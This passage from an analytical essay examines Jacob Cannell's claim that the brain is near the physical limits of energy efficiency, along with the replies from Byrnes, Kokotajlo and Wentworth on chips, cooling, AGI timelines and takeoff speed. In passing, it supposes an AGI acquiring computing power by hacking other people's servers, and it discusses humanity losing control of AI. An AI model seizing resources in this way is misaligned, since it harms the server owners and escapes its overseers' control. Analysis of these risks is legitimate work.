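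Cannell replied that people rate GPUs by how many operations they can perform, however badly a program uses them, and that he was rating the brain's hardware the same way. The comparison is fair for hardware, but it means that even a correct estimate of the energy per synapse would not limit how much thinking a better-organised machine could do with 10 watts.

### Outside estimates of the brain's efficiency

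In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked two physicists about the brain and the Landauer limit. Its researcher Joseph Carlsmith had calculated that 20 watts could power at most about 10²² bit erasures per second. Both physicists accepted this as a rough upper bound but thought the brain did far less computing than that.

In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel calls it very unlikely that the brain's computing is anywhere near the Landauer limit. Most of what happens in a brain, such as cell upkeep, produces heat without computing anything. The nerves that signal a leg to kick use far more energy than their short message requires, partly because such a complicated system needs redundancy. Riedel adds that people have built special devices that come close to the limit but no useful computer that does, so it seems reasonable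 to guess that evolution has not solved such a hard engineering problem either.

David Wolpert had a similar view of nerve fibres, which use very complicated machinery to send a single bit. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), he had found that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, compute within about two orders of magnitude of the limit. He expected neurons to be much worse, though he said he didn't know. He also presumed that evolution had strongly optimised the brain's energy use, because the brain uses so much energy. These opinions are compatible, since a well-optimised design can still be far from what physics allows. They count against Cannell's thesis as a statement about thermodynamics, but not against his narrower claim about conventional computers.

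Physiologists have found a good deal of evidence for that kind of optimisation. During a nerve impulse, sodium flows into the cell, which must later pump it out. The review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that the inflow is only 25% above the theoretical minimum for this mechanism. In experiments described in *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance*, Harris and colleagues changed how easily ions could pass through synapses on the route from the eye to the visual cortex. The synapses transmitted more bits per second at higher conductance, but the most bits per joule at their natural conductance.

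These results show that evolution tuned the parts well, but they don't show whether a different kind of part would do better. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* gave the example of a 1980s transistor, which might waste almost nothing given its design and still be far worse than a modern one.

In *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, Levy and Calvert (2021) estimate that the cortex as a whole uses 0.1 watts for computing and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. This supports Cannell's view that moving information takes more energy than processing it. But they also find that neurons fall short of the ideal efficiency for computing by a factor of 10⁸. And if the paper's category of computing roughly matches Cannell's, the upper end of his range for synapses can't be a true minimum, because the cortex already uses less.

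In *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, Ma and Guo (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that the brain computes and communicates using 1.26 times the energy of the Landauer limit. They simulated groups of model neurons arranged in spheres, the largest with 15,600 neurons, and studied the repeating patterns of activity. Scaled up to a human brain, their model could perform 6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, thousands of times Cannell's highest figure.

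Ma and Guo's result is weak support for Cannell because it describes the maximum capacity of a model, and a living brain may use very little of that capacity. In one comparison with digital hardware, they assume that differences in impulse timing as small as about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds can carry information, although real impulses last around a millisecond.

The estimates differ so widely because nobody knows how much computing the brain does, although researchers know its power consumption to within about a factor of two. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports an analysis from neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar's laboratory, which found that a brain working on a task uses only 5% more energy than a resting one. A resting brain also computes, so researchers can't find how much energy thinking uses by subtracting the resting figure from the figure during a task.

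### Cooling

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, extended the objection that Cannell's temperatures for a smaller brain assume cooling by radiation alone. Blood and heat sinks cool by direct contact, so the heat flow depends on how steeply the temperature falls across the material. Halving the brain's width would halve the length of its wires and the power they use. The surface area would shrink to a quarter, but heat would have half as far to travel, so the temperature could stay the same. Wentworth was not confident that this would work so neatly in practice.

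Cannell replied that he had given the temperatures only to show the need for active cooling, and that what mattered was power per unit of surface area. In a smaller brain, shorter wires would save energy, but the synapses would use as much as before, so each square centimetre of surface would still have to lose more heat.

He is right about that, but his own figures suggest that engineers can handle the heat. He gives about 1,000 watts per square metre for the brain and nearly a million for a 2021 GPU. A brain a tenth as wide, running at the same 10 watts, would reach 100,000 watts per square metre, about a tenth of what the GPU's cooling already handles. The need for cooling may help explain the size of animal brains, but we can infer little from it about the limits of machines. Cannell agreed that the cooling argument was not one of his core claims.

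### How much room chips have left

*Brain Efficiency* also argues that GPUs were already close to their own limit in 2021. Such a chip has around 10 billion transistors, and about half of them switch in each of its billion cycles per second. At 1 eV per switch they would use about 1 watt, but the real chip uses about 100, two orders of magnitude more. Cannell then allowed for ten minimal pieces of wire per transistor, which reduced the gap to one order of magnitude. This allowance relies on the tile model, so two orders of magnitude is the safer reading of his figures.

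The gap is much larger when measured against the Landauer limit. By Cannell's numbers, each switch uses more than 100 eV, several thousand times kT ln 2. Riedel also spoke of thousands of kT per operation in conventional computers. Wolpert put silicon computers seven or eight orders of magnitude above the limit, but gave no derivation.

Cannell's limit also assumes a chip that performs the same logic at the same speed. A better design could do less work or move less data. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* quotes figures from Dally and colleagues: adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 fJ, but fetching them from memory takes about 1.3 million fJ. When Yudkowsky cited a report that analog arithmetic could use a hundredth of the energy of digital arithmetic, Cannell thought it sounded about right. He agreed that GPUs were far from the best way to run neural networks on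 existing transistor technology.

Cannell predicted that engineers might fit another hundred times as many transistors onto a chip, but would improve each transistor's energy efficiency by less than a factor of ten. An increase in operations per joule would not by itself disprove this, because chipmakers have also gained efficiency by moving from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and then 8-bit ones. A fair test has to compare operations of the same precision and separate savings in the transistors from savings in memory and design. Both kinds of savings make AI cheaper to run, so AI hardware could become much more efficient even if he is right about transistors.

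## Whether energy efficiency bears on AI timelines

### From efficiency to forecasts

Moore's Law is the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argued that the brain's distance from the physical limits determines how much of that trend will be left once machines match the brain. If brains are six orders of magnitude short of the limits, an AI that designed its own chips might make the remaining improvement, which he expected to take two decades, in much less time. Such a rapid rise from human level to far beyond it is called a hard takeoff, or "foom". If brains are already near the limits, engineers will have used up most of the possible improvement by the time they match them, so the takeoff must be slower.

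Cannell also concluded that if brains are efficient, AGI first becomes feasible near the end of Moore's Law, and he believed that end was close. In the comments he called his case "an argument for short timelines" because it implied that the brain can't be doing much more computation than current GPUs. Some people explained the absence of AGI by supposing that the brain computes many orders of magnitude more than any chip, and he wanted to rule that out.

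That conclusion doesn't depend on Cannell's energy limits. If physics permits operations that use much less energy than he assumed, a 10-watt brain could in principle compute far more than he allowed. But Byrnes got a similar figure without relying on energy limits, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He counted about 10¹⁴ synapses, each passing on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and treated a signal as roughly one operation. The result is at most 10¹⁴ operations per second, about what one high-end gaming GPU could do at the time.

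### Byrnes's route to a fast takeoff

Byrnes had objected in January 2022 that a wasteful algorithm, running on hardware that drew hundreds of kilowatts, could match some of the brain's abilities before efficient chips existed. Fast progress could then come from better code, more training or more chips, which the programmers could buy or the AGI could get by hacking into other people's servers. He deliberately left out better chips because he used "hard takeoff" to mean one that lasts days, weeks or at most months, and designing and manufacturing new chips seemed much too slow for that.

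This greatly weakens Cannell's inference about takeoff, because the room left for improving transistors limits only the slowest of these routes. Part of the disagreement is about speed. In 2023 Cannell defined the foom he was arguing against as a leap from one person's abilities to those of a whole civilisation within days or hours. A three-month takeoff would fall outside his definition but would be fast enough to worry Byrnes.

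Cannell also argued that software has little room to improve. Evolution and AI researchers had searched in very different ways and arrived at similar algorithms, which he took as evidence that both were close to the best possible. Byrnes thought this was weak evidence, since a third kind of algorithm might be much better than either. He later pointed out that the two searches were not independent, because AI researchers took the idea of adjustable connections from neuroscience.

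### What inefficiency costs

In his 2023 post about wires, Byrnes estimated the electricity cost of running an inefficient AGI. A machine that needs 1,000 times the power of a 20-watt brain draws 20 kilowatts. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, that costs $2 an hour, much less than a skilled worker's wage in a rich country.

Chips would cost more than electricity even on Cannell's own figures. He estimated that early AGI would need about 1 kilowatt per agent, a hundred times as much as a brain, and that power and cooling would cost about $2,000 a year. Renting the GPU, with power included, would cost around $5,000 a year on vast.ai, or $20,000 for the models sold to businesses. At those rates, Byrnes's 20-kilowatt machine would cost between $11 and $46 an hour, including power. An inefficient AGI might therefore struggle to compete with low-paid workers, but mainly because of the price of chips.

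Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, made the objection most bluntly. He asked who would care if an AI used ten thousand times as much energy per computation as the mathematician John von Neumann but was smarter than him in every way and thought a thousand times faster. Cannell replied that energy must matter, because nobody could afford to train an AGI that used a billion times as much energy as a brain. Kokotajlo answered that an AGI that consumed a billion kilograms of cheese per second would not be viable either, but forecasters can safely ignore cheese. He said energy was a constraint but not a "taut" one, meaning that it did not actually hold developers back.

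Cannell thought the threshold was lower than a billion. An AGI has to outcompete people, so in his view it can't be 10,000 times less efficient than they are. But 10,000 times the power of a 10-watt brain costs only $10 an hour at Byrnes's electricity price, and many professionals earn several times that.

The limit is tighter for robots, which have to carry their own power supply. In 2022, Cannell blamed the lack of self-driving cars partly on a car's power budget, which he put at around 200 watts. That obstacle proved surmountable, and by November 2026 Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune.

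By the end of their exchange, Cannell and Kokotajlo were close to agreement. Cannell agreed that energy was probably not a binding constraint on the cost of early AGI, and repeated that the main obstacle was missing knowledge. He described the end of Moore's Law as a series of barriers. Chips that do one thing at a time had already hit theirs. Energy would stop GPUs next, and only neuromorphic chips, which like the brain keep memory and computation in the same place, could improve much further. Kokotajlo said he would not have objected if the original post had included that explanation. He still suspected that they disagreed about timelines and takeoff, and expected AGI to come from bigger models on huge supercomputers sooner than from new insights.

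John Wentworth objected more generally that limits on a 10-watt brain do not apply to engineered machines. Evolution was limited to brains that an animal could feed and cool, but engineers can use more power. Another commenter compared birds, which fly a long way per calorie, with aeroplanes, which fly much faster because jet fuel is cheap. Even if Cannell is entirely right about the brain, a designer with a larger power budget could still build something far more capable.

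### Whether electricity could stop a takeoff

Cannell had a better argument about the total number of AGIs. He wrote that the world's power supply could not support much more artificial computing than human brains already do. In 2023 he gave an example in which matching one brain takes 10 GPUs and 10 kilowatts. A superintelligence with the brainpower of 10 billion people would then need 100 billion GPUs and 100 terawatts, or about forty times the world's electricity supply. If hardware could improve by six orders of magnitude, as he thought Yudkowsky assumed, 100 megawatts and 100,000 GPUs would be enough.

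Byrnes thought GPUs would run short long before electricity did, and Cannell's example supports this. Cannell estimated that the chips Nvidia produced in 2021 had the computing power of about 5 million brains. At that rate, Nvidia would have needed 20,000 years to make 100 billion GPUs of that class, so the shortage of chips was far worse than the shortage of power. Electricity could eventually become the scarcer of the two if chip production keeps growing much faster than electricity generation.

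One commenter concluded from Cannell's figures that electricity would limit a takeoff to about a billion brains' worth of computing. The AIs would then be roughly as capable as human civilisation, though much better coordinated. Kokotajlo thought humanity would have lost control long before that. He also objected to measuring ability by energy. SpaceX's staff consume about as many calories as the same number of ninth-graders, but no one would say the two groups differ in ability only because of coordination. Cannell replied that the difference was knowledge and training. He added that a few large minds with more than human experience might have a strong advantage over many human-sized ones, and Kokotajlo agreed. A limit on electricity may therefore cap the eventual size of an AI population, but it offers little protection against losing control.

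Cannell also expected a limit on how fast early AGI could think. A brain-sized model doesn't fit in one GPU's memory, so he expected it to need about 1,000 GPUs. Those GPUs could run 1,000 copies at roughly human speed, but not one copy a thousand times faster. A company with a million GPUs could run a thousand different minds, with a thousand copies of each. If he is right, early AGI would gain more from running many minds at once than from thinking faster.

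### Whether the brain does deep learning

Byrnes and Cannell disagreed about how many GPUs AGI needs and how suddenly it will come. In 2023 Byrnes said that wire losses had little to do with this disagreement, which came from their different views of how the brain learns. He had described those views in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022), which includes Cannell's replies. Both think that AGI's learning algorithms will resemble the brain's, but Cannell expects them to be much closer to today's deep learning than Byrnes does.

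Cannell based his view partly on energy, reasoning that if physics leaves only one efficient way to build a mind, economic pressure will push AI towards it. Byrnes saw no reason why a completely different algorithm couldn't approach the same physical limit. His objection is sound, because a limit on the energy of an operation doesn't determine which operations a mind has to perform. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* similarly argued that even if future neuromorphic chips keep memory and computation together, they would resemble a brain only superficially, as a fighter jet resembles a sparrow in having wings.

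Because they disagreed about learning, Cannell and Byrnes also disagreed about how soon researchers would find the algorithms needed for AGI. Cannell wrote, "Ideas are cheap, hardware is not," arguing that testing an idea takes a lot of computing. He expected researchers to find the missing algorithms once many groups could afford as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. Byrnes doubted this, since people often discover useful algorithms decades later than they could have. Judea Pearl published belief propagation, a method for reasoning about probabilities, in 1982, and Byrnes wondered why nobody had published it in 1962 or even 1922. He would not have been surprised if somebody built AGI only 10 or 20 years after many groups had enough computing power for it.

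### How many GPUs an AGI needs

Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a single gaming PC from January 2023 could run an AGI as capable as von Neumann at human speed, once the algorithm had been refined for several years. In a December 2025 update, he used the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, to illustrate why copying a machine's inner workings takes far more computing than doing the same job. The console generally ran at 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to reproduce it perfectly on a 3-gigahertz PC, although 25-megahertz PCs had played the same games well enough in the 1990s. Likewise, an AGI might do what the brain does without simulating its neurons.

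Cannell's main objection was about memory. He counted about 5 bits for each synapse, or 10¹⁵ bits in all. Byrnes estimated that about a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge found in a large language model (LLM, the type of AI behind chatbots), and extrapolated to about 10¹¹ bits, or 10 gigabytes, for the whole cortex. Cannell argued that using memories compressed so tightly would require much more computation. A reply under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* adds that GPUs reach their advertised speed only when multiplying dense blocks of numbers, whereas few of the brain's synapses are active at any moment.

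In June 2024 Byrnes raised his estimate to as much as 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised 9,000 books. He kept his 75% figure. But 100 gigabytes would not fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed for the PC, so his case for a single machine became weaker.

Byrnes's figure of one GPU and Cannell's figure of a thousand both imply about one GPU per agent, since Cannell's thousand GPUs run a thousand agents. The two men differ on the smallest project that could build AGI. If it takes a thousand GPUs, governments have some chance of noticing. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that one gaming GPU will probably be enough even to train an AGI from scratch, which would put it within reach of tens of thousands of groups.

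He also expects the change to be abrupt. He thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, and that the AI won't need to improve itself first. *AI 2027* has millions of person-years of work going into the same step. Byrnes's main evidence is that a single brain design, simple enough for the genome to specify, lets people learn everything from farming to rocketry. This shows that such a design exists, but not that perfecting one will take researchers so little work. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake.

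### The forecasts so far

In October 2022 Cannell gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032. He expected that between 2026 and 2032 the largest training runs would reach about 10²⁵ operations, matching the computation in a human upbringing to age 30. A month later Byrnes guessed that the missing algorithms would take 5 to 30 years, with another 5 to 10 years to make them work, which implies AGI between 2032 and 2062. By June 2025 his range was "probably 5–25 years", or 2030 to 2050. Byrnes expects a longer wait than Cannell does, though he also expects a more sudden takeoff.

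None of these dates has passed, but AI progress since then has mostly favoured Cannell's view that deep learning leads towards AGI. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. The tasks are largely in software, and the models descend from the LLMs that Byrnes thinks will never reach superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

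One of Byrnes's examples has also dated quickly. In 2025 he cited the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that was still unsolved despite a $1 million prize, to show that an important idea can elude people for a long time. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This doesn't refute the analogy, since people had missed the proof for more than 160 years. But it makes Byrnes's expectation that LLMs will contribute no more to finding new algorithms than ordinary research tools such as Google harder to believe. His test of what LLMs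 can't do is founding a company and bringing it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help, which differs from finding a proof because a computer can't check each step.

Cannell wrote in 2022 that anyone who knew the brain's remaining secrets could train 1,000 agents on about 1,000 GPUs, in a month or less, for around $1 million. Nobody knows those secrets, so the claim remains untested, and the success of LLMs neither confirms nor refutes it. He added that the world could support billions of such agents without dramatically increasing its power production. That looks optimistic, because even one billion agents at 1 kilowatt each would use more than 40% of the electricity supply he assumed later that year.

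He also predicted that GPUs would overtake all human brains in total computing power in about a decade, or around 2032. He described the growth behind this as 200% a year, which usually means tripling, but his figures fit annual doubling. Tripling would bring the date forward to about 2028. With annual doubling, the chips made from 2021 to the end of 2026 would equal roughly 300 million brains, or about 4% of humanity. At Byrnes's figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second for a brain, a tenth of the one Cannell used here, the same chips would equal 3 billion brains.

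Neuromorphic chips have not displaced GPUs, but neither man expected them to by now. Both thought the first AGIs would run on ordinary chips, and Byrnes expected the switch to neuromorphic chips to come later than Cannell did. Byrnes's claim that GPUs will run short before electricity cannot be tested directly until there are AGIs to run. A local shortage of grid connections would not settle it, because a data centre can wait years for power in a country with plenty of electricity overall.
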